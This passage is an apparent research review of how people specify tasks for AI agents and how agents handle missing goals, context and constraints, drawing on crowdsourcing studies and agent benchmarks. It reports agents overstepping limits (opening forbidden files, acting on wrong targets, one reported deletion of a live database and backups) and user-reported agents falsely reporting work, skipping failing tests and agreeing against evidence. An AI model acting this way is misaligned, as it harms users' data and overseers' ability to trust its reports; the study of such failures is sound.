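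Riedl and Weidmann also scored the participants' prompts for perspective-taking, or signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew or intended. People who did more of this were better at working with AI but no better at working alone. When a person did more of it than usual, the AI's next response also tended to be better.

This fits with Hinds's finding that experts misjudge what novices can do. Knowing accounting and knowing what to tell an agent about a set of accounts seem to be partly separate skills. But in these tests, both the person and the model had a complete written question to work from, and the task took only minutes. Someone writing a long specification could leave out much more.

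### What requesters learn from wrong answers

Instructing an agent is more like instructing crowdworkers than office staff. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, requesters publish small tasks, such as labelling photographs, and strangers do them for a small payment. These workers have never met the requester or attended a team meeting, so they depend almost entirely on the written instructions to understand the task.

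Requesters often have no clear idea of what they want until they publish a task and see the workers' mistakes. Steven Dow and colleagues called this "understanding through failure", in research that Petridis and colleagues cite as background. For example, a requester who sees workers label a cartoon dog as a dog has to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether cartoons count.

In *Prototype Tasks* (2017), Gaikwad and other members of the Crowd Research Collective suggested that requesters often share the blame with workers for such results, because they write confusing instructions and don't say enough about edge cases. The researchers recruited seven experienced requesters, who each designed three types of task. A small group of workers tried the tasks and commented on them, and the requesters then revised their designs. The feedback exposed vague instructions, missing examples, bad grammar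 and pages that did not work properly. The researchers then compared results from the original and revised tasks, using random assignment to keep the workers' ability equal. The requesters preferred the results of the revised tasks nearly two-thirds of the time.

The study had only seven requesters, and they judged results from their own designs. The researchers had shown them in advance what the results should look like, so they were learning to explain a known requirement, whereas Dow's requesters were discovering what they wanted. Even though the seven were experienced and knew the target, they wrote instructions that a few strangers could help them improve.

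Such faults are common in published tasks. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which presents a tool for designing crowdsourcing tasks, cites a survey of 56 tasks in which 28 per cent had incomplete, unrelated or ambiguous instructions. Most of these instructions were incomplete, and none were completely unclear. Workers who meet an ambiguous instruction may make up their own interpretation based on similar tasks they have done before, and their answers may still look like everyone else's.

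*In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) repeats the common advice that requesters should label some of the data themselves before publishing a task. The accountant could similarly comment on three lines of the report before asking an agent to comment on the rest.

Two differences limit how far these lessons apply to agents. First, an agent won't turn down a job because the instructions are long, which removes one reason to be brief. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, notes that more detailed instructions can improve the results but make fewer workers take the task, because they have more to read and understand. Second, small crowdsourced tasks fail quickly and cheaply, so a requester can learn from twenty mistakes before paying for the full set. This is rarely possible with a project that takes an agent a week.

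### Sharing work with an AI teammate

In the largest experiment on how people divide work with an AI agent, Ju and Aral (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2026) randomly paired 2,234 people with either another person or an agent based on GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to produce ads for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could chat, edit the text, and choose or generate pictures, but the agent could not submit an ad. Nobody was told whether their partner was a person or an agent, but among those paired with an agent, 94.5 per cent of the people who answered a later question about their partner identified it correctly.

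People with an AI partner sent 56 per cent more messages than people with a human partner and made 73 per cent fewer direct edits to the text. More of their messages concerned the task, such as a request for an image of a professional at a desk. Fewer were social or emotional, such as the apologies human pairs made for fetching coffee. People with an AI partner also submitted 50 per cent more ads per person. Raters judged that these ads had better text but worse pictures than those made by human pairs.

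Ju and Aral report that participants delegated 58 per cent of the text to an AI partner and 50 per cent to a human one. The 50 per cent is true by definition, because two people's shares of the same text always average 50 per cent. The 58 per cent counts all the text the agent wrote, including text that participants hadn't asked for. The software prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act, so the figure is a better measure of who wrote the text than of what participants chose to delegate.

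There is better evidence that people adjusted to their partner as they went along. After they praised the agent's work, its share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise had no such effect in human pairs. People seem to have tried the agent out, seen what it was good at and then given it more to do, as a manager might with a new member of staff.

Human pairs who spent more of their messages on social and emotional matters produced more ads. But people working with an AI partner who talked more about the task produced better text and pictures, and those who talked more socially produced worse ones. Together with Weidmann and colleagues' result on positive emotion, this suggests that building rapport is the management skill least useful with agents. However, the researchers randomly assigned partners, not conversation styles, so people who were better at the job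 may have talked about it more.

The experiment took place in October 2024, and today's agents are far more capable. Participants could also watch every change as it happened, so they did not need to write a complete specification in advance.

Watching an agent closely and giving it feedback don't guarantee a better result. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG had 523 early-career professionals do realistic client work with an AI agent, and compared the results with those of agents working alone. The McCombs School of Business reports in *Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI* that 50.1 per cent of participants beat the agents, 25.8 per cent roughly matched them and 24.1 per cent did worse. Those who did worse had scored as well on basic professional skills as those who did best. They also criticised the agent's work, but often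 over irrelevant points or in ways that steered it in the wrong direction.

The most successful participants framed the problem for the agent, based the work on established methods in their field and refined it over several rounds. This suggests that instructing an agent takes skill beyond professional knowledge. But the researchers sorted people by their results before comparing how they had worked, so the study does not prove that copying these habits would help. KPMG also has an interest in concluding that the gap "is coachable", because it advises clients on training staff to use AI.

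### Does management experience help?

No published experiment appears to have given experienced managers and comparable non-managers the same long tasks to delegate to agents and compared the finished work. Several well-known writers on AI nevertheless believe that management experience helps. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, argues this in the essay *Management as AI superpower* (2026). Mollick gave a class of mostly executive MBA students, many of them working managers or doctors, four days to create a start-up with AI tools. Few had ever written code, yet most of their prototypes had a working core feature. Mollick estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier classes did in a semester, and credits their practice in defining problems and recognising good work.

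This is Mollick's opinion, based on teaching experience. Earlier classes did not have the AI tools, so the comparison cannot separate the students' management skill from the effect of the AI. No group of non-managers took the same course either. The essay's more useful observation is that many professions already have documents for handing over work, such as a film director's shot list or US Marines' written orders. Mollick thinks good ones explain the purpose, the limits of the person's authority, what counts as finished and what to check before reporting back. He says these documents work very well as prompts but gives no measurements. An expert who already has one could try it with an agent.

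Anthropic's analysis of programming sessions is the closest thing to a direct test. It counted a session as a verified success if a language model judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained firm evidence, such as code that passed its tests. Among sessions that produced code, people in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above the 34 per cent for software professionals. The average for all occupations outside software was 29 per cent.

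Anthropic's researchers suggest that management skills may transfer to directing an agent. They also offer another explanation, that managers may be more likely to confirm explicitly when they have what they wanted, which can count as evidence of success. The researchers had no employment records, so the language model inferred each person's occupation from the session. It may have labelled people as managers partly because they delegated clearly. In that case, the result would show that clear delegation is associated with success, whether or not the person has ever managed anyone.

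Some of these managers may also be former programmers. The software developer Simon Willison thinks that quite a lot of management experience carries over to coding agents. He also knows many people who gave up coding when they moved into management and have now returned to it with AI. Their success could come from their experience in either programming or management.

The differences between occupations were small, with all ten of the largest groups within seven percentage points of software professionals. Expertise in the task mattered more. Users whom the language model rated as novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for those it rated intermediate or higher. These figures account for differences in the type and estimated value of the work. The rating depended on how precisely people worded their directions, what they asked the agent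 to check, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them, so it partly measures how well they specified the task. An accountant who had never programmed but could state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce would count as an expert, whether or not they managed a team.

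## What missing goals, context and constraints do to an agent's work

Few specifications are complete, so it helps to know which omissions do the most damage. One way to find out is to take a task that agents can usually do, remove part of its specification and run the task again. Huang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *AM-BENCH*, the benchmark that divides a specification into goal, context and constraints.

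### One task in seven versions

The researchers adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks. The tasks include filtering bank transactions, reviewing expense claims, scheduling meetings across time zones and setting permissions on a shared folder. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, with a limit of five minutes per run. This makes 20,160 runs.

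In the scheduling task, for example, the agent has to find three possible times for a customer meeting and draft the invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and "validation packets". The descriptions of the tools that open them also include warnings that these tools expose private account details and credentials and aren't needed for the task. The version with constraints missing removes both the prohibition and the warnings but keeps the tools.

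Huang and colleagues scored every run in three ways:

- Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps.
- Compliance means that its actions stayed within the constraints of the complete version.
- Success means both, so a finished report counts as a failure if the agent opened a forbidden file to write it.

The complete version is the standard for all seven, even where the agent never saw the relevant rule. The table's last two columns are about the agents' questions. All figures are percentages.

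| Version of the task | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs in which the agent asked | Estimated success if someone had answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
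| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

### Unfinished work and forbidden work

In 80 per cent of runs without a goal, agents broke no rules but did not complete the task. For example, one complete request is to count the lines in a file. The version without a goal includes the file's location and a list of prohibitions, but not what to do with the file. It is sensible for an agent to stop and ask, but nobody replied to the agents in this experiment, so a run that stopped there counted as incomplete. However, not every agent that left the task unfinished had asked a question. For one combination of model and harness that the researchers examined closely, 112 of 141 runs without a goal ended unfinished with every rule kept, and the agent asked a question in 55 of those 112.

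Agents also left most work unfinished when there were gaps in the context, and they used the most computing in these cases. When the request didn't make clear which source to use, agents processed 69 per cent more text on average than with the complete request, probably because they were finding and comparing possible sources.

When constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with the complete specification (77.5 per cent against 77.0), but they stayed within the intended limits in only 4.7 per cent of runs. None of the 2,880 runs did both, regardless of model or harness.

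A broken constraint is the hardest failure for an expert to see, because the finished work can still be exactly right, as in the example of the payroll files. In one task, agents summarised a website's access logs. Across two harnesses, the larger DeepSeek model wrote twelve reports, half with complete instructions and half with ambiguous constraints, and all twelve were byte-identical. The agent had broken the rules on what it could open in five of those runs, and an expert could not have told which five by reading the reports. When the goal is missing, the expert is likely to notice, because the agent asks a question, produces the wrong document or produces nothing.

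The agents had not been told the rules, so the 4.7 per cent should not be read as disobedience. Some of the requests encouraged the violation. The scheduling request with constraints missing tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", and a new employee would probably have opened the files too. The tasks were also designed so that a forbidden tool was always available and seemed helpful. The figure therefore measures how far an agent's actions can depart from what the person wanted when no one has stated the limits, in situations designed to make this likely. There would be fewer violations in an office where the agent had no access to payroll.

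Success with complete instructions also poorly predicted which model would handle incomplete ones best. Of the five models, the two from OpenAI had the highest success rates on the complete tasks and the lowest on average across the incomplete ones.

### What answers to the agents' questions could recover

Huang and colleagues estimated how much better the agents would have done if someone had answered them. They took every run in which the agent explicitly asked for information or permission, and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. All other runs kept their actual results. For each run,

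estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the success rate of the three matching runs with complete instructions. The gain from clarification is the average of this estimate minus the average of J.

Across the ambiguous and missing versions, the gain was about 15 percentage points for goals, 8 for context and 3 for constraints. The gain depends on how often agents asked and how much complete instructions would have raised success in the runs where they did. With the goal missing, agents asked in 31.8 per cent of runs, and complete instructions would have raised success in those runs by about 76 points, so the overall gain was 0.318 × 76 ≈ 24 points. With constraints missing, the increase in the runs where agents asked would have been almost as large, about 65 points. But agents had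 no sign that a rule was missing and asked in only 4.9 per cent of runs, so the overall gain was 0.049 × 65 ≈ 3 points.

The formula assumes that any question, however narrow, recovers all the missing information, and that the agent then works as if it had known everything from the start. A question about the file format would therefore also recover the rule about payroll. If an agent opened a forbidden file and asked afterwards, the formula would not count the violation. If agents asked something in every run, every version would score 76.5 per cent, because each result would be replaced by one from the complete task. The estimates are best read as a measure of how often agents asked when asking could have helped. Real answers to the same questions would probably recover less.

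How often the agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. The same five models asked in 26.6 per cent of the incomplete runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. Agents might also ask more often when somebody is there to reply. Tests with someone to answer produce different rates, but they also use different tasks.

Huang and colleagues advise users with limited time to state the constraints first, then the goal, then the context. This is reasonable given their results, since agents rarely ask about constraints and violations of them are hard to see. But they did not test whether people who follow the advice get better work.

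### What models guess without being told

Users leave many requirements unstated because they expect the model to meet them anyway. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three writing tasks: travel advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20, in rotation, so that the researchers could compare how well a model met the same requirement when it was stated and when it wasn't. They counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98 per cent of the model's outputs met it.

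By this strict standard, three models guessed 41.1 per cent of the unstated requirements. They did best on format, at 70.7 per cent, presumably because most users want similar things, such as a summary at the beginning. They guessed only 22.9 per cent of conditional requirements, which apply only in some cases, such as warning a traveller about the weather when it could affect their plans. The second figure is more worrying for experts, because professional exceptions are usually conditional too. In two other tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models guessed 25.1 per cent of unstated requirements overall.

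A model that meets an unstated requirement may stop doing so after an update. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o between May and August 2024, the model became 48 per cent less likely to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. Across the updates that Yang and colleagues examined, performance fell by more than 20 points on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Results also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another when a requirement was unstated, so adding an unrelated instruction could change whether the model met it. An accountant who reuses the same skill file every month could lose a useful feature of the report without changing the file.

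Stating every requirement can also cause problems, because models follow long lists less reliably. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time. With 19 at once, GPT-4o met 85.0 per cent of them on average and Llama 3.3, a smaller model, met 79.7 per cent. Some requirements conflicted, but many that the models missed had no obvious conflict with the others. An automatic search for the best selection of requirements to include shortened the prompts by over 40 per cent and slightly improved the smaller model's results, largely by leaving out requirements it already met by default. A person writing a request can't easily make that selection, and a new model may need a different one. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones can probably follow longer lists.

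Checking the output is a slow way to discover an unstated requirement. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs someone would have to read to notice a missing one with probability p:

N = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − r × v × n),

where r is the share of cases in which the requirement matters, v is how often the model violates it in those cases, and n is the chance that the reader notices. Suppose it matters in one case in five, the model gets half of those wrong and the reader never misses a violation. A 95 per cent chance of discovering it then takes 29 outputs. For a monthly report, that is nearly two and a half years.

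### When an agent acts on a guess

Agents also delete and change things, so their wrong guesses can be harder to correct than those in a piece of writing. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 69 routine jobs in the operation of live software, such as deleting an old branch of code, undoing a release or silencing an alert. Each job has one correct and safe action. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the request for each job, varying how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how much harm a mistake could do. They gave all 2,208 requests to five combinations of model and harness, which could act without approval.

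Depending on the combination, agents overstepped in 27 to 46 per cent of all runs. This means that they acted on the wrong object, did more than the job required, or both. As a share of the runs in which they acted at all, it was 56 to 68 per cent. (The abstract gives these higher figures as shares of all runs, but they match the detailed results only as shares of runs with an action.)

Agents did by far the worst when the request left unclear which object to act on. When the request named the exact object, 67.9 per cent of the agents' actions were correct and went no further than necessary. When it used a phrase like "the old one" that could refer to several objects, that share fell to 8.6 per cent, and in three-quarters of cases the agents acted on something the user hadn't meant. Vague wording about the action was less harmful, because an agent that knows which object is meant can often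 work out what to do with it.

In *AM-BENCH*'s terms, the target is part of the context. Missing context mostly left work unfinished in *AM-BENCH*, but a wrong guess about the target could remove someone else's files. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which an agent, reportedly working on a test system at PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups.

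Higher stakes hardly made the agents more careful. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs when the system was contained and in 64.0 per cent when it was shared or live. They asked more questions when the target was less clear, but not when a mistake would be more harmful. One explanation is that an unclear target suggests an obvious question ("Which branch?"), while danger on its own doesn't. The share of runs in which they asked questions ranged from 1.7 per cent with DeepSeek's model to 44.5 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 in Anthropic's own harness.

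Two of the three models were small, inexpensive versions, and companies often require a person to approve risky actions, so the percentages don't predict how often accidents happen at work. Still, the results suggest that naming the exact file, account or record is among the most useful things a user can do, and it usually takes only a few words.

### What experienced users report

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied agent failures through users' complaints rather than through benchmarks, whose requirements are chosen by researchers. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect, excluding those where the model wasn't capable enough. They found 6,623 failures and sorted them into 23 types in seven groups.

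| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans | Departs from a plan the user approved | 26.8% |
| False reports | Reports an update that it never made | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | Takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social conduct | Agrees with the user against the evidence | 6.8% |
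| Exposing information | Reveals customers' names | 2.5% |
| Gaming the goal | Skips a failing test so that the tests pass | 1.9% |

These shares show what people post about, which may differ from what happens most often. The researchers therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users of agents, mostly software engineers and researchers. Each user read short scenarios for five types of failure, so only 14 to 17 people rated each type. Excessive agreement was among the most familiar, experienced by 15 of 17 people. Eleven of 17 had seen an agent run on without making progress. Only 5 of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, and 1 of 14 had known one to expose information. But users rated these last two failures the most severe, both above 4 on a scale from 1 to 5.

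The types of failure that users considered most severe were also those they expected to be hardest to notice (correlation −0.61). These include bypassing security, taking serious steps without asking and misreporting completed work. The ratings are opinions, and about half came from people who had never experienced the failure they were rating. Still, they are consistent with the identical reports in *AM-BENCH* and give a reason to doubt the low counts, since users can't report violations they didn't notice.

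Mittal and colleagues did not record whether users had stated the expectation that the agent broke, but their definitions allow a rough division. In 13 per cent of the reported failures, the agent broke an explicit instruction, so a fuller specification would not have prevented them. Three other types usually involve expectations the user had not stated: spending far more time or money than the task warrants (9.1 per cent), taking a serious step without checking first (4.2 per cent) and planning work the user never wanted (1.8 per cent). Departing from the expected procedure and going beyond the task can break either stated or unstated expectations. In one scenario based on real posts, the user had told the agent to work in a single folder, but it changed files elsewhere. False reports are a separate problem, because users shouldn't need to specify that the agent must tell the truth about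 its work.

As long-term changes, participants most often proposed new instructions, which made up 36 per cent of their remedies. For failures involving the limits of authority, they tended to restrict what the agent could do, and for false reports they checked the work themselves. One participant whose agent had gone beyond its task now spells out the limits of each job and reviews the actual changes instead of relying on the agent's summary.

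## Whether agents notice a gap and stop to ask

The agents that Huang and colleagues tested asked a question in about a third of the runs without a goal, but in only one in twenty of those without constraints. An agent that doesn't ask may have missed the gap, or noticed it and carried on. These failures need different remedies, because better ways of finding gaps won't help an agent that already finds them but doesn't ask.

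Most tests record only whether the agent asked, so they can't distinguish an agent that missed a gap from one that noticed it and didn't ask. Su and Cardie (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten language models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. A typical ambiguous question was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised between 60 and 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones. But when simply given the questions, the models almost always answered directly. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, and did so for at most about 5 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

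The recognition figures slightly overstate the models' ability to spot ambiguity, since the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask, although no passage can show which film the user has in mind. Agents may have the same problem, since they collect a lot of such material as they work. But the test used trivia questions, where a wrong guess does little harm, and its newest models date from early 2025.

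### Software issues with the details removed

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tested agents on longer tasks. It started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. Human reviewers had judged each issue sufficiently specified. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote each one as a short summary that kept the technical terms but dropped most of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. GPT-4o also played the user, with access to the full issue and the names of the files that needed changing. If the agent asked for anything else, GPT-4o replied that it didn't have the information.

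The researchers measured three steps:

1. Detecting the gap. Agents received either a complete or a shortened issue and could ask questions. A good agent would ask about the shortened issues and leave the complete ones alone.
2. Asking. The researchers estimated how much new information the agent's questions brought in.
3. Using the answer. They compared how many issues agents solved with the summary alone, with the summary and compulsory questions, and with the full issue.

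To test detection, the researchers also varied the instructions. The neutral version said that the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The table shows how often each model asked, as a percentage.

| Model | Neutral: asked about shortened issues | Neutral: asked about complete issues | Strong: asked about shortened issues | Strong: asked about complete issues |
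|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Llama asked questions about as often whether or not anything was missing, so its questions don't indicate that it noticed gaps. Encouraging models to ask made Claude Sonnet 4 both more thorough and more selective, but DeepSeek-v2 almost stopped asking. An instruction such as "ask me if anything is unclear" may therefore affect models very differently. The table also can't show whether Qwen 3 Coder missed every gap or noticed some and continued without asking, because the researchers inferred detection from questions.

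When the researchers required the models to ask questions, all six solved more of the shortened issues, by up to 74 per cent in relative terms, but none did as well as with the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-issue result, the two older Claude models up to 80 per cent, DeepSeek-v2 59 per cent and Llama 54 per cent.

The Sonnet models asked about four questions per issue, usually after searching the code for anything they could find out themselves. Qwen 3 Coder asked six and got slightly more information, but didn't always use it. When the simulated user told it which files to change, it often searched for them anyway, and it solved 52 per cent of those issues, compared with 55 per cent of the others.

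The gaps in the summaries were probably easier to notice than real ones. Vague issues from real users often include an error message or a few lines of code, which can make a report look complete, but the summaries left out most of these. The models are also old by now. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest in the detection test, in May 2025.

### A second agent that looks for gaps

One solution when agents don't stop to check is to give the checking to a separate component. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tried this on a shortened version of the same benchmark. A main agent reads and edits the code, while an intent agent, which writes no code, follows the record of the work so far, looks for missing information, and calls for a question to the user when it finds a gap. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

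The pair solved 69.4 per cent of the issues. A single agent told to check for gaps at every turn solved 61.2 per cent, and one that couldn't ask questions solved 54.8 per cent. Edwards and Schuster report 70.8 per cent with the full issue, so the intent agent made up for nearly all of the loss from shortening the issues.

*Ask or Assume?* also tested a single agent that was told the issue was incomplete and had to ask questions before it started. This agent scored 70.4 per cent. The model could evidently ask good questions and use the answers once it was told that something was missing. Real users can't give that warning, because they usually think their request is complete.

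The intent agent also skipped questions where they would have helped little, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a guide for users of OpenAI's programming agent Codex that summarises the study. It asked questions on 68.8 per cent of the issues, averaging three per issue. It solved 76.9 per cent of the rest, almost the same as the 77.6 per cent for the agent that couldn't ask.

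The timing of the questions suggests why separating the intent agent from the agent doing the repair might help. The single agent asked 44 per cent of its questions late in the work, when it had probably already built on a guess. The two-agent system asked 85 per cent of its questions in the early and middle stages. An agent in the middle of a repair has a plan to finish, and each step that works makes the plan look sounder, whereas the intent agent has no plan of its own. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, since the second agent also adds computation and a second reading of the request.

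Separating an agent's confidence in its action from its uncertainty about the request may matter more than using separate agents. An agent can be certain that a command will delete a folder and still be unsure whether the user meant that folder. A single confidence rating can hide that doubt. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt that has the model rate its confidence in the action and its uncertainty about the request separately. On several benchmarks, this improved the model's decisions about when to ask.

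The intent agent did much worse in a retest by other researchers. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming problems, each with a list of the questions an agent ought to ask, and 80 complete ones. On average across four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the intent agent raised the share of necessary questions that agents asked from 19.3 to 23.6 per cent, but the share of their questions that were necessary fell from 41.6 to 33.0 per cent. The success rate on incomplete problems hardly changed. GPT-5.5 solved 1.2 percentage points more of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.6 points fewer.

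One possible reason is that these problems are short and self-contained, so the intent agent has almost no record of work to examine. Their gaps also tend to be small, such as how the program should format its output, whereas the shortened issues had lost most of their content. Like the programming problems, an expert's request probably lacks only a few details.

### What asking gains and costs in longer tasks

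Pu and colleagues built LHAW from three benchmarks: office work in a simulated software company (TheAgentCompany), repairs to real code (SWE-Bench Pro) and jobs that combine several online tools (MCP-Atlas). They deleted one or two details from tasks that agents could complete, at least in part. Because agents can often infer a missing detail, the researchers ran each shortened task several times and classified the resulting 285 variants by what happened:

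- Outcome-critical (121 variants): every run failed.
- Divergent (94 variants): at least one run succeeded, but the runs ended differently.
- Benign (70 variants): every run succeeded, so the agents had evidently worked out the detail.

This is a more reliable way to tell whether a gap matters than having someone judge by reading the request. But the classes depend on the models tested, and a better model might infer details that these could not.

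Questions helped most on MCP-Atlas. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the tasks with complete instructions (the researchers had selected them partly for this), 47 per cent with shortened instructions, and 78 per cent when it could also ask the simulated user questions. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 100, 42 and 74 per cent. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about 7 points, even though GPT-5.2 asked questions in 87 per cent of its runs. Agents struggled with these tasks even with complete instructions. All these results count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded, which is a lenient measure because an accountant normally gets only one report.

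*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap on a similar benchmark. Programming agents with full information solved 80 to 90 per cent of the problems within three attempts, but with partial information and a tool for asking a human, the best solved around 30 per cent.

How often a model asks also depends heavily on the set-up. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 100 sessions per model on shortened office tasks from the same benchmark, again with a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions (87 per cent in Pu and colleagues' study), Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent (79 per cent), and Gemini 3 Flash in none (32 per cent). When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came, on average, when the work was 43 and 50 per cent complete, respectively.

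To account for how often agents interrupt the user, Pu and colleagues divided the gain from asking by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points, but GPT-5.2 gained 0.07 points per question and Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.17. GPT-5.2 therefore asked more than twice as many questions for the same gain.

The researchers then told Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. When the instructions described a supervisor waiting in a live session to answer, it asked 266 questions and completed 25.6 percentage points more of the tasks' checkpoints than when it asked none. When they described a very busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 it asked the executive. Someone who writes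 a long specification could add a sentence about when they are available, though DeepSeek-v2's results in *Ambig-SWE* suggest that not every model will respond as expected.

A language model reviewed the runs in which agents asked questions, looking for common faults. The most frequent was poor wording, usually because the agent had combined several questions in one. The reviewing model found this in 97 per cent of GPT-5.2's runs and 45 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's. This fault is debatable, since many users might prefer one message with three questions to three interruptions. GPT-5.2 also had clearer faults, misinterpreting the reply in 30 per cent of its runs and asking more than it needed to in 38 per cent. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26 per cent of runs with questions, but in 48 per cent of those that failed.

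Vague wording can be worse than leaving a detail out. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color", agents often made a confident wrong guess, while deleting the detail sometimes made the gap visible. Similarly, agents in *AM-BENCH* asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous.

### Research reports that answer another question

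Deep research agents search the web and academic papers for answers to a complex question, then write a long report with citations. If an agent guesses wrongly about what the user meant, it can produce a long report on a slightly different subject. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) began *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* by studying what people leave out of such questions. Over two weeks, three junior researchers used one of these agents for their own work and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied with the answers. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information included a limit on scope, such as a period or population, in 45 per cent of cases, a precise technical term in 37 per cent and a preference about the answer in 33 per cent.

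The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, gave the edited questions to three agents and classified the responses. They counted a response as showing no awareness if the agent didn't acknowledge the ambiguity in either its report or its recorded reasoning. The table gives the shares, as ranges across the benchmarks, when all three kinds of information were missing.

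| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

When only one kind of information was missing, the agents asked for clarification even less often, in at most 9.5 per cent of cases. Nobody had told them that a question might be incomplete. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are also fairly small models, trained specifically for this kind of research using complete questions.

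The missing details made the reports much less complete. On one benchmark, DR Tulu's score for covering what the full question required fell from 0.79 to 0.29. But the share of cited documents that supported the claims, about 50 per cent for DR Tulu and 70 per cent for GPT-5.4, did not fall significantly, so checking the references would not reveal the gap. One full question was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out, the agent wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A student new to the subject might not notice this error, although a doctor would see it at once.

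Stating an assumption didn't improve the scores. In three of the four conditions, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for those that showed no awareness of the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents state assumptions mainly when a question is especially unclear, while the gaps they overlook are often ones they can fill correctly by luck or habit. The scores also cover only the first report, so they don't capture the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that the reader can see and correct it.

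### Why agents keep going

Edwards and Schuster write that current agents are "largely optimized for autonomous execution". Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues point out in *SWE-INTERACT* that software benchmarks typically give the agent complete requirements at the start and score what it builds on its own. An agent trained on tasks like these never needs to ask questions, so it learns to work without asking them.

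If a request has a gap and nobody is there to answer questions, asking is the agent's worst option. Suppose an agent can't tell which of two budgets to use. Guessing succeeds half the time, but asking ends the run with nothing finished and scores zero. Training that rewards finished work will favour guessing, even though an accountant who could answer in five minutes would much rather be asked.

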